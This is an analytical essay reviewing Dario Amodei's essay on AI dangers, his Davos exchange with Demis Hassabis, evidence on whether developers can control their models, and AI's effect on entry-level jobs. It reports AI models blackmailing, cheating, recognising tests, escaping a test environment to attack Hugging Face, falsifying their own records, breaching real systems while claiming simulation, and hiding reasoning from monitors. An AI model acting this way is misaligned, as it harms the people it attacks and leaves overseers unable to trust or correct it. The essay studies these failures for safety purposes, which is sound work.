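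Amodei gets his five dangers by changing what the adviser knows about the country. It might be hostile. It might obey anyone, including terrorists. A dictator or a company might control it. It might be peaceful but so productive that it wrecks everyone else's economy. Or it might change the world too fast. In discussing each danger, Amodei mostly assumes that people have solved the earlier ones.

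Treating the dangers separately makes the argument easy to follow, but they would probably arrive together. Amodei also concedes that some defences make other dangers worse. For example, taking time to build AI safely could let authoritarian states catch up, and a government that overreacted to terrorism could put everyone under surveillance.

### AI with aims of its own

Amodei thinks a hostile country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", though whether it would try is a harder question. It would have no bodies, but it could control existing robots, design new ones or pay people to act for it.

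Some people think AI models would not rebel, because they do what their training teaches them and have no more reason to turn on people than a robot vacuum cleaner does. Amodei, who attributes this view to Yann LeCun, replies that models have already deceived, cheated and blackmailed in tests, although their developers did not want them to.

Many pessimists think a sufficiently capable AI is bound to seek power. They argue that a model that learns to write apps, prove theorems and design drugs will find that power helps with all of these, and will apply that lesson to the real world. Amodei considers this too theoretical. He says Anthropic's research suggests that models absorb many humanlike characters, or "personas", from their training text. Later training seems mostly to select among these rather than give the model one overriding goal.

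He still thinks things could go badly wrong, in ways that are hard to predict. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel. It might decide that humanity deserves to die because people eat animals, or that it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players. He argues that if AI is intelligent, independent, consistent in pursuing its aims and hard to control, people can see the danger without knowing which of these will happen. He calls the risk real, but denies that disaster is inevitable or that anyone can show from first principles that it is probable.

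Amodei doubts that several AIs could keep one another in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and the models may therefore fail in similar ways. Suppose each of five models had a 10% chance of turning hostile. All five would turn hostile in only one case in 100,000 if these chances were independent, but in one case in ten if the models shared the same flaw.

Amodei's main defence is to train a model's character. Anthropic does this with a "constitution", a document of values and principles included in the model's training. Researchers can then use mechanistic interpretability to look inside the model and check whether the training worked. Amodei also wants companies to monitor their models in use and publish the problems they find. Since some companies will not do this voluntarily, he supports laws that require openness, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE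 Act.

### Misuse by individuals

Amodei argues that the ability and the motive to commit terrorism rarely occur together. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the skill. AI could supply that skill by guiding a novice through weeks or months of work, much as technical support guides a customer. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

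Amodei writes that the best objection is that very few people would carry out a biological attack even if they could. An attacker might catch the disease, and most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for months of work. He thinks this is "very flimsy protection", because the small chances of an attack add up.

Suppose, for illustration, that a million people could carry out an attack with AI's help, and that each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is then about 10% in a year and 39% over five years. If each person is ten times less likely to attack, the five-year figure falls to about 5%. The result depends heavily on a rate nobody knows, but an attack that could kill millions would be worth preventing even if the chance of it were only 5%.

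Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with such weapons and runs separate programs, called classifiers, that detect and block dangerous answers. Classifiers account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. No law required companies to use them when Amodei wrote, so a competitor could save money by dropping them. He therefore expects the weapons risk to require legislation sooner than the risk of AI acting on its own.

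He also wants companies that make DNA to order to screen for pathogens. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He thinks early detection, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines would also help, but expects less from them because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise a response.

### Misuse by governments and companies

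Amodei thinks people should probably worry substantially more about those who would use AI to take or keep power. Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. Swarms of armed drones could replace the soldiers. AI could also read a whole population's messages to find dissidents, wear down people's beliefs with personalised propaganda, and advise a ruler on strategy as a "virtual Bismarck".

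His list of those who might do this starts with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries other than China with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one. He does not think nuclear weapons would reliably deter such an attempt, because AI might help an attacker find nuclear submarines, or a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment to retaliate.

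Amodei would deny China advanced chips and arm democracies with AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". That rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge because democracies may need them, but he wants oversight that prevents a handful of people from commanding a drone army alone. He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses and closer public scrutiny of AI companies.

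*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the opposite lesson, arguing that if AI is this dangerous, competition between great powers is "suicidally reckless" and only international cooperation will do. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports the chip controls but doubts that Amodei's adversarial approach will end well. Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, except perhaps against bioweapons, which dictators have reason to fear too. An obvious drawback of his plan is that democracies give autocracies a reason to race by saying they want enough of a lead to contain them.

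### Economic disruption and the unforeseen

Amodei worries about concentrated wealth as well as lost jobs. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP, which would be $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote, and AI could create fortunes in the trillions. Citizens have influence in a democracy partly because the economy needs their work, and they could lose that influence if AI did the work instead.

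Amodei proposes better data on job losses, and says AI companies should steer their customers towards doing more with the same staff. He also wants more philanthropy (Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth) and progressive taxes, which might target AI companies. He admits that these measures would mostly buy time. Mowshowitz thinks that no distribution of wealth would restore the public's leverage. That seems right, since taxes can replace workers' lost income without making employers need them again.

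The last category covers side effects of success. People might live much longer or alter their own minds. An AI might invent a religion and convert millions, or direct someone's every move towards a "good" life without freedom. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) objects that Amodei offers no defence against these effects. He does hope that trustworthy AI will help people foresee such problems, but that depends on people solving the other dangers first. *The Adolescence is Already Here*, a largely sympathetic reply, argues from observation rather than measurement that some of these effects already show in how users of today's models think, decide and relate to others.

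### What the essay adds to the stage remarks

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found the remedies more newsworthy than the warnings, most of which Amodei had given before. The remedies are also the essay's main addition to what Amodei said at Davos. There he recommended withholding chips from China and described using mechanistic interpretability to address models' bad behaviour, but otherwise spoke mostly in general terms about what companies and governments must do. He did not mention on stage that democracies and AI companies might also abuse AI.

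Amodei's recommendations in the essay are milder than his language at Davos, where he spoke of "such a crisis" that people should devote almost all their effort to getting through it. He wants to begin with transparency laws and add stronger rules only if stronger evidence appears, because he thinks premature rules would cause a backlash. This could work if the evidence arrives early enough, but if powerful AI is one to two years away, governments would have very little time to collect the evidence, agree on what it means and pass a law.

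### Hassabis's view of the risks

Hassabis said much less about the dangers. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he called AI a "dual purpose technology" that bad actors could use for harm. He also worried about whether the systems themselves would be technically safe. He was sure people could solve that problem, and called it "very tractable", provided they had time, focus and the best minds working together. He said safety would be much harder to achieve if the work was split among rival projects racing each other.

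Much of his optimism depends on the "if". A few minutes earlier, he had described competition between companies and between the United States and China, so he seems to have thought that the science was manageable but that cooperation might not be. He gave little reason for confidence in the science beyond his belief in human ingenuity. More time helps researchers fix the flaws they know about, but Amodei warns in his essay of flaws in training that might become evident only "when it is too late".

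### Is the silent galaxy a warning about AI?

An audience member at Davos asked whether the Fermi paradox, our failure to see other intelligent life in the galaxy, is a reason to expect AI to destroy us.

Sagan's reasoning helps to explain why anyone would make that connection. He estimated that our galaxy alone has about a million technical civilisations, in an article that Cosmic Search published. The number that exist at any one time, *N*, is the rate at which they arise, *r*, multiplied by how long they last, *L*:

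N = rL.

If a new civilisation arose every ten years and each lasted ten million years, a million would exist at any one time, but only ten would if each destroyed itself after a century. The lack of signals from other civilisations might therefore mean that they do not last.

Hassabis replied that AI could not be the reason we see no alien civilizations, because then we would see "paper clips coming towards us". He was alluding to a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paper clips turns everything it can reach into them. An AI that killed its makers would outlive them and could spread through the galaxy, but astronomers see no sign of one, and no Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures built around stars to capture their energy. Hassabis guessed that humanity was already past the "Great Filter", the step that almost no life gets through, and that this step was probably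 the evolution of multicellular life.

His reply is a good argument against catastrophes in which AI destroys its makers and then expands visibly, but not against those in which AI helps a civilisation destroy itself. An engineered plague or a war fought with AI weapons, both among the dangers Amodei lists, could leave nothing behind to build Dyson spheres. A hostile AI might also not try to expand.

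Probability theory makes the limit of the argument clear. Let *E* be the hypothesis that life rarely gets past an early step, and *Q* the hypothesis that civilisations usually destroy themselves and leave nothing visible. Both predict silence almost equally well, so by Bayes' rule

P(E | silence) / P(Q | silence) ≈ P(E) / P(Q).

The silence barely changes the odds between them, so we need other evidence to choose, such as how hard each step in evolution was. According to Mayr and Sagan (1996), even most sceptics of the search for alien intelligence think life could well have begun elsewhere. That view fits a filter somewhere after life's origin. But multicellular life is a surprising candidate for the hardest step, because it evolved separately on Earth in animals, plants, fungi and other groups.

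If the filter is behind us, as Hassabis guessed, we can't judge our chances with AI from the apparent absence of alien civilizations. He did not offer the guess as reassurance, and concluded that what happens next is "for us to write as humanity".

### The pessimists' reply

Mowshowitz thinks much of the essay is good, but finds it weakest on people who are more worried than Amodei. Amodei warns against "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk. He does not name anyone who thinks this way. He also writes that the case for doom assumes an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal".

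Mowshowitz calls this a strawman and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says the number of goals is irrelevant. Suppose an AI values paper clips (*p*), staples (*s*) and giant clocks (*c*), and tries to maximise

U = 2p + 3s + 1000c.

More matter and energy would let it make more of all three, so it has as much reason to seize resources as an AI whose only goal is making paper clips.

Yudkowsky is right about this, and Amodei's wording misstates the argument. But the calculation assumes that the AI maximises something, and Amodei's evidence about personas is a reason to question that. Most people want things that money can buy but do not rob banks, because they also care how they get the money. Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over" such complexity and act optimally, but experiments on today's models cannot settle whether it would.

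Amodei has a weaker answer to the criticism that he leaves out what happens next. Mowshowitz argues that the country of geniuses Amodei describes would quickly build something smarter than itself, so AI would not stay at that level. Amodei writes that AI may be only one to two years from building its successors without people, but he treats this mainly as a reason to stay ahead of authoritarian states. He does not explain why defences that work on present models would still work on much more capable ones. Mowshowitz is more worried than Amodei, but not because he expects powerful AI sooner. He has put the chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 at less than 10%.

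Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". In the essay, Amodei says much more significant action will depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

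The best defence is that Anthropic was describing its own conduct in 2023, while Amodei was mostly discussing laws that would bind companies that don't believe in the danger. He says a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs itself. The distinction is reasonable, but it becomes harder to rely on as powerful AI gets closer, because decisive evidence might come only from a system that people can no longer control.

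### Does adolescence promise adulthood?

Calling this period an adolescence could obscure the fact that companies choose when to release a model. Puberty isn't a choice, and most teenagers grow up without anyone planning it, so the metaphor could suggest that maturity will come with time and that accidents along the way are nobody's fault.

In Amodei's essay, however, the adolescent is humanity, and he leaves open whether it will survive. Tax Research UK interprets the image as humanity gaining strength before judgement. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* compares humanity to a teenager with the keys to a supercar, who may mature or "flame out". Big Think quotes Sagan as saying that only a "pitiful few" civilisations would escape being trapped by their technology and their passions.

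The criticism applies better to how the adolescence begins. Amodei calls it inevitable, and writes that powerful AI was probably bound to come once people had invented the transistor. If others would build it almost as fast anyway, Anthropic bears less responsibility for building it. But even if powerful AI was bound to come eventually, it did not have to come this decade, because the date depends partly on what companies like his decide.

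### The author's interests

Quartz called the essay a "positioning statement". Amodei describes the money to be made from AI as a trap that makes restraint very difficult, and Quartz replied that he is in the trap himself, "collecting revenue". Kahn adds that safety helps sell Claude, because the work that makes it less dangerous also makes it more reliable for business customers, and that the constitution Amodei often mentions sets Claude apart from its rivals. Kahn does not think this makes Amodei insincere. In City AM's *How seriously should we take Anthropic founder’s ‘civilisational threat’ essay?*, the writer's friend is harsher and sees an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a company frightens people and then offers them the rules it wants.

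One test of this is whether his proposals would cost Anthropic money. The transparency laws he supports apply to Anthropic but exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million, whereas a company trying to keep out newcomers would want the laws to burden them too. He also suggests taxes that might fall on AI companies in particular. Chip controls, however, hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His disagreements with the US government have not obviously hurt the company either, since he says its valuation rose more than sixfold in the same year.

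Amodei's company sells AI models, which is a good reason to check his claims with people who don't sell them. Mowshowitz and Stewart are two such people, and both think he understates the danger.

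## Can developers keep control of their models?

On the evidence up to December 2026, developers cannot reliably keep control of their models. They have greatly reduced some kinds of misbehaviour in tests, but their newest models are also better at recognising tests. During 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

### The question and the answers

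Late in the Davos session, Minton Beddoes raised the danger of "a kind of all-powerful malign AI". She thought Hassabis and Amodei had been somewhat sceptical of people who expected disaster. But she said that over the past year models had proved "capable of deception, duplicity", and she asked whether this had changed their view of the risk.

According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei said that he had always been concerned about keeping control of AI models, and that Anthropic's early research on the problem was "very theoretical". The company had since documented more and more bad behaviour in its models, and was trying to address it with mechanistic interpretability, which he compared to neuroscience. He rejected "doomerism" because he did not think that people were helpless or that disaster was the most likely outcome. He thought people could learn to control AI through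 science if they worked together, but that something could go wrong if companies built it badly or raced ahead without guardrails.

Minton Beddoes then asked Hassabis a broader question, so he never said what he thought of the deception. He called technical safety "very tractable" given enough time. Nobody can test that claim directly, because developers have not had the extra time, but it is possible to check whether they are getting better at finding, explaining and removing bad behaviour.

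### The experiments of 2025

Minton Beddoes didn't name any experiments. The best known at the time was Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. A model could learn from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so 96% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a real office.

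In his essay, Amodei describes another experiment, in which Anthropic told a model not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad character, and began to misbehave in other ways too. When the researchers instead told it that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the tasks, the wider misbehaviour stopped.

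By the end of 2025, models often suspected that they were being tested. Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research tests models for deception, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that signs of this rose from 1–2% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% with an experimental model. Some models searched for the file containing the grading program. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they strengthened it. Anthropic had seen something similar in the blackmail experiment. When asked to consider whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested.

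These results make good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. They also weaken a common argument for dismissing bad behaviour, that models misbehave only because they can tell the scenario is fictional.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigate what the models had done and why.

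METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for another way to get a passing score. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the scoring worked.

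The agents went ahead with the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scoring program would read those records. METR found falsified passages, all small, in about 7% of the records it evaluated. The falsification may be the most worrying finding for human control, since investigators depend on such records to work out what happened.

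METR's account also has limits. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records to examine, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR called "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR said it had disclosed in the report every removal important to the conclusions.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. This is only partly reassuring, because developers are the first to use their most capable models, often before they have finished testing them. Tests done just before a public release may therefore come too late.

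One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". The attack helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace, and he wrote that every leading company should act as if it had happened to them.

### Claude models in real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic later found a fourth case. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

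At first Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had written that their targets were simulated. It changed its mind in September, saying in its longer assessment that it had been wrong to treat the models' written reasoning as firm proof of their beliefs. It now described the behaviour as misaligned because the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it called biased reasoning, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic called the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment. In each, one model had worked alone on its assigned exercise, and none had tried to hide what it did.

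Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran parts of the exercise, the model usually carried on. Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It placed malicious software in a public code library and later got into a security company's database, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation.

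Anthropic tested how far Mythos 5's evidence supported that belief. It showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the evidence came from real systems in about 1% of cases. The researchers then reran a key moment with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model was about as likely to go ahead as before. It abandoned its original plan only when told outright that the target was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

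Reminders also wore off quickly. When researchers told Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of runs. If it took three more steps after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. The real exercises took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an instruction given at the start might have little effect by the end.

Some of Anthropic's other defences would have done better. Its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably, and it believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

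Anthropic was judging its own models, and it has asked METR to investigate independently. It also searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. But other organisations have found similar behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In August the institute described another test, in which agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

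### What interpretability can and cannot show

In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote that researchers might come to understand the inner workings of AI before it became overwhelmingly powerful. This already had some support when he spoke at Davos. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

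Researchers showed this by changing the model's internal state. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. To find the direction that corresponds to "this is a test", researchers can take the average activations for texts that look like tests and subtract the average for similar texts that don't. If *h* is the model's current activations and *v* is that direction, they then replace *h* with

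h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. With its awareness of tests reduced in this way, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time. The method only partly suppressed the awareness, and changing a model's activations can have side effects, so 8% is a rough figure. But researchers had found a problem that ordinary testing had missed completely.

The investigation of Mythos 5 was less conclusive. Anthropic used one tool that describes activations in a paragraph of plain English and another that measures how closely they resemble those that normally come before a given word. The first can produce false descriptions, and the second gives only scores for single words. Together they "weakly" suggested that the model was sometimes less sure of the simulation than it claimed. Anthropic said it still trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers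 had more experience interpreting them. It also found no single root cause in the model's training, and its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Interpretability can therefore raise or lower suspicion and sometimes expose a misleading test, but it cannot yet establish what a model believed or certify that the model is safe. Anthropic has adjusted its research accordingly. Its interpretability team spent years mainly trying to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

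One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI were weakening, some faster than expected.

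Lindsey also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This matters because training a model's character is Amodei's main defence against AI that pursues its own aims. If a model behaves well only in situations like those it trained on, developers have to anticipate the dangerous situations. Anthropic had not anticipated a hacking exercise that was partly real and could not be solved within its intended limits.

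### Are newer models better behaved?

In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was also the most prone of the tested models to leave its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. On a new test of biased reasoning, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates of Anthropic's production models since the Claude 4 series. Extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on that test, which may explain some of the improvement.

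Independent tests have found large differences between developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

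| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The models that cheated least include some of the most capable, so greater capability need not bring more cheating. Google's two models also cheated at very different rates, which suggests that a developer can do a lot about the problem. Even the lowest rate could matter, because companies give agents so many tasks. If an agent had a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, regardless of what it did on the others, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred tasks (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰).

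The main reason for caution is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts in Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend.

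A simple calculation shows why the 96% matters. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share *a* of scenarios, breaks the rules at rate *s* when it does, and at rate *n* when it doesn't. The overall rate is

r = as + (1 − a)n.

If, for illustration, the overall violation rate *r* is 3% and the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test *a* is 96%, then the violation rate when it suspects nothing, *n*, could be anything from zero to 75%. It would be 75% if every violation came from the 4% of scenarios in which the model suspected nothing. A rate that high is unlikely, but when a model nearly always suspects a test, a low overall rate is very little evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't.

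Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation and attacked real systems. The newer models in Anthropic's replication took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. So a developer can't assume that a model will behave at its best whenever it suspects a test. Its behaviour depends heavily on whether it thinks someone is judging its conduct or that nothing it does is real.

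Opus 4.7 shows that a good result on one test guarantees little about a model's other behavior. UK AISI placed models partway through an attempt at sabotage to see whether they would continue. Mythos Preview continued 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Yet Opus 4.7 had attacked a company it had identified as real in all four of the runs that Anthropic later disclosed. Those attacks showed recklessness, which is a different fault from sabotage, so the two results are compatible.

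### Is the problem solvable, given time?

The best evidence that developers can keep control of their models comes from faults that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten such faults, including deception and flattery, out of a model. The best methods significantly reduced all ten. They also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, though those researchers had at most eight hours, very little time for such work. Still, if AI can do some of this research, faster AI development might also bring faster progress on safety.

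That help is most reliable where a computer can score the result. Faults are harder to deal with if nobody has thought to test for them, or if they appear only when a model detects no sign of being checked. *Returning to ARC* argues that even optimists expect current methods to fail once people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when it is pointed out to them. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the methods might all fail together. The Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models were "pretty well aligned", but remained very worried about future ones.

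Amodei argues for more time because today's models are worth studying in a way that earlier ones were not. He compares alignment work on 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce" the risk. The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 makes this plausible, though the newer model still took harmful actions in Anthropic's simulation.

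The evidence is stronger for Amodei's claim that time would reduce the risk than for Hassabis's confidence that people would solve the problem. Developers can use time to fix the faults they find, but they found the worst faults of 2026 only after models had entered real systems, and the models are becoming harder to monitor. Hassabis's view would have stronger support if a developer predicted, before release, how a model would behave in situations unlike its training, and the prediction proved right in real use.

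## Will AI take entry-level office jobs?

By December 2026, AI had taken far fewer than half of entry-level office jobs, and the main studies found no widespread job losses. But young people in the United States, France and Sweden were finding it harder to get into the occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists could not yet say how much of this was due to AI.

### Amodei's forecast

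At Davos, Minton Beddoes reminded Amodei of his mid-2025 forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could be gone within one to five years. "One to five years as of six months ago, I would stick with that," Amodei replied, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. The period therefore still runs from mid-2026 to mid-2030. He was warning of a possible loss, and only of junior office jobs.

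Amodei pointed out that his forecasts seemed inconsistent, since AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years but need up to five to take half of the most junior jobs. He explained that replacing people takes time and that workers adapt. About 80% of people used to farm, he said, and when machines took over that work, people moved into factory jobs and later knowledge work. He worried that AI would keep improving exponentially until "it will overwhelm our ability to adapt".

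The number of people out of work because of AI is roughly the number it displaces each year multiplied by the years each of them needs to find another job. If AI displaces 1% of office workers a year and each needs six months, about 0.5% are out of work at any time. If it displaces 10% a year and each needs two years, about 20% are. The displacement rate and the search time are likely to rise together, because people who lose their jobs at the same time compete for the same vacancies, and AI may learn the job that someone is retraining for. The move out of farming took generations, so many families made it when children chose different work from their parents, but five years is too short for that.

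Companies do seem to be changing slowly. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France between February and April 2026. Among firms with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, mainly in support functions, but only 31% of those users, or about one firm in five overall, had already seen productivity gains. Asked for the main obstacle to using AI more, 38% said they lacked uses for it. The survey left out finance, which employs many junior office workers, so it may understate how far AI has spread in the jobs Amodei had in mind. The firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment.

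### Hassabis's view

For about the next five years, Hassabis expected "the normal evolution when a breakthrough technology arrives". Some jobs would be disrupted, and new ones would appear that were more valuable and perhaps more meaningful. But he thought 2026 might bring the first effects on junior jobs and internships, and said his company could perhaps feel a slowdown in hiring. He would advise undergraduates to become "unbelievably proficient" with AI tools, which cost almost nothing and have capabilities that even their makers haven't had time to explore. He thought this might prepare students for a profession better than a traditional internship.

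That advice is more useful to an individual student than to students as a group. Someone unusually skilled with AI can beat other applicants, but if every graduate has the same skill, employers won't necessarily have more vacancies and may need fewer people for the same work. Internships also teach things that are hard to learn from a chatbot, such as how to handle a difficult client.

Amodei could foresee Anthropic needing fewer people, first in junior posts and then in intermediate ones. But he suggested that he and Hassabis might differ only in their timelines. He had a point, because Hassabis's reassurance covered only the years before AGI. After that, Hassabis said, "we would be in uncharted territory". By October Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, which leaves much less time for ordinary adjustment than he had described at Davos.

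Asked whether governments grasped the scale of the change, Hassabis said there was not "anywhere near enough work going on". He was constantly surprised, even when he met economists at places like Davos, that more of them were not thinking about what would happen. Many economists were already studying how AI had affected employment so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) cite more than 20 other recent papers on the subject in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, but say they make no predictions about future effects. Hassabis's complaint is therefore fairer about the economy after AGI than about the labour market now.

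He worried less about money than about where people would find meaning and purpose, which many now get partly from their jobs. He thought there might be ways to share the new wealth more fairly, though he did not know whether the right institutions existed. He said the problem of meaning might "strangely" be harder to solve than the economics. He was still optimistic, because people already do many things for reasons other than economic gain, "from extreme sports to art", and he expected them to explore the stars as well.

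Purpose may be a harder problem than money, but money has to come first. Most people who climb mountains or paint in their spare time pay for it with wages, their own or someone else's. A 22-year-old who cannot find a first job faces both problems at once, possibly long before AGI arrives.

### Is there a fixed amount of work?

Minton Beddoes was more sceptical than either guest. She said there was no discernible effect on the labour market yet. American unemployment had risen, but the studies she had read suggested that companies had overhired after the pandemic. If anything, firms were hiring people to build AI. She asked Hassabis whether economists were right that new jobs would appear.

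The "lump-of-labour fallacy" is the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. The amount is not fixed, because cheaper goods and services attract more customers, and customers who save money can spend it on something else. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes how AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but can also make workers more productive and so increase demand for them.

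The balance depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose AI makes each worker *g* times as productive and the price falls in proportion. If the quantity that customers buy is proportional to the price raised to the power −ε, where ε is the elasticity of demand, the number of workers needed changes by a factor of

g^(ε − 1).

If productivity doubles and the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 1.5, employers need about 41% more workers. If ε is 0.5, they need about 29% fewer. A software company's customers might well want twice as much software at half the price, but an accountant's clients may not want twice as many tax returns.

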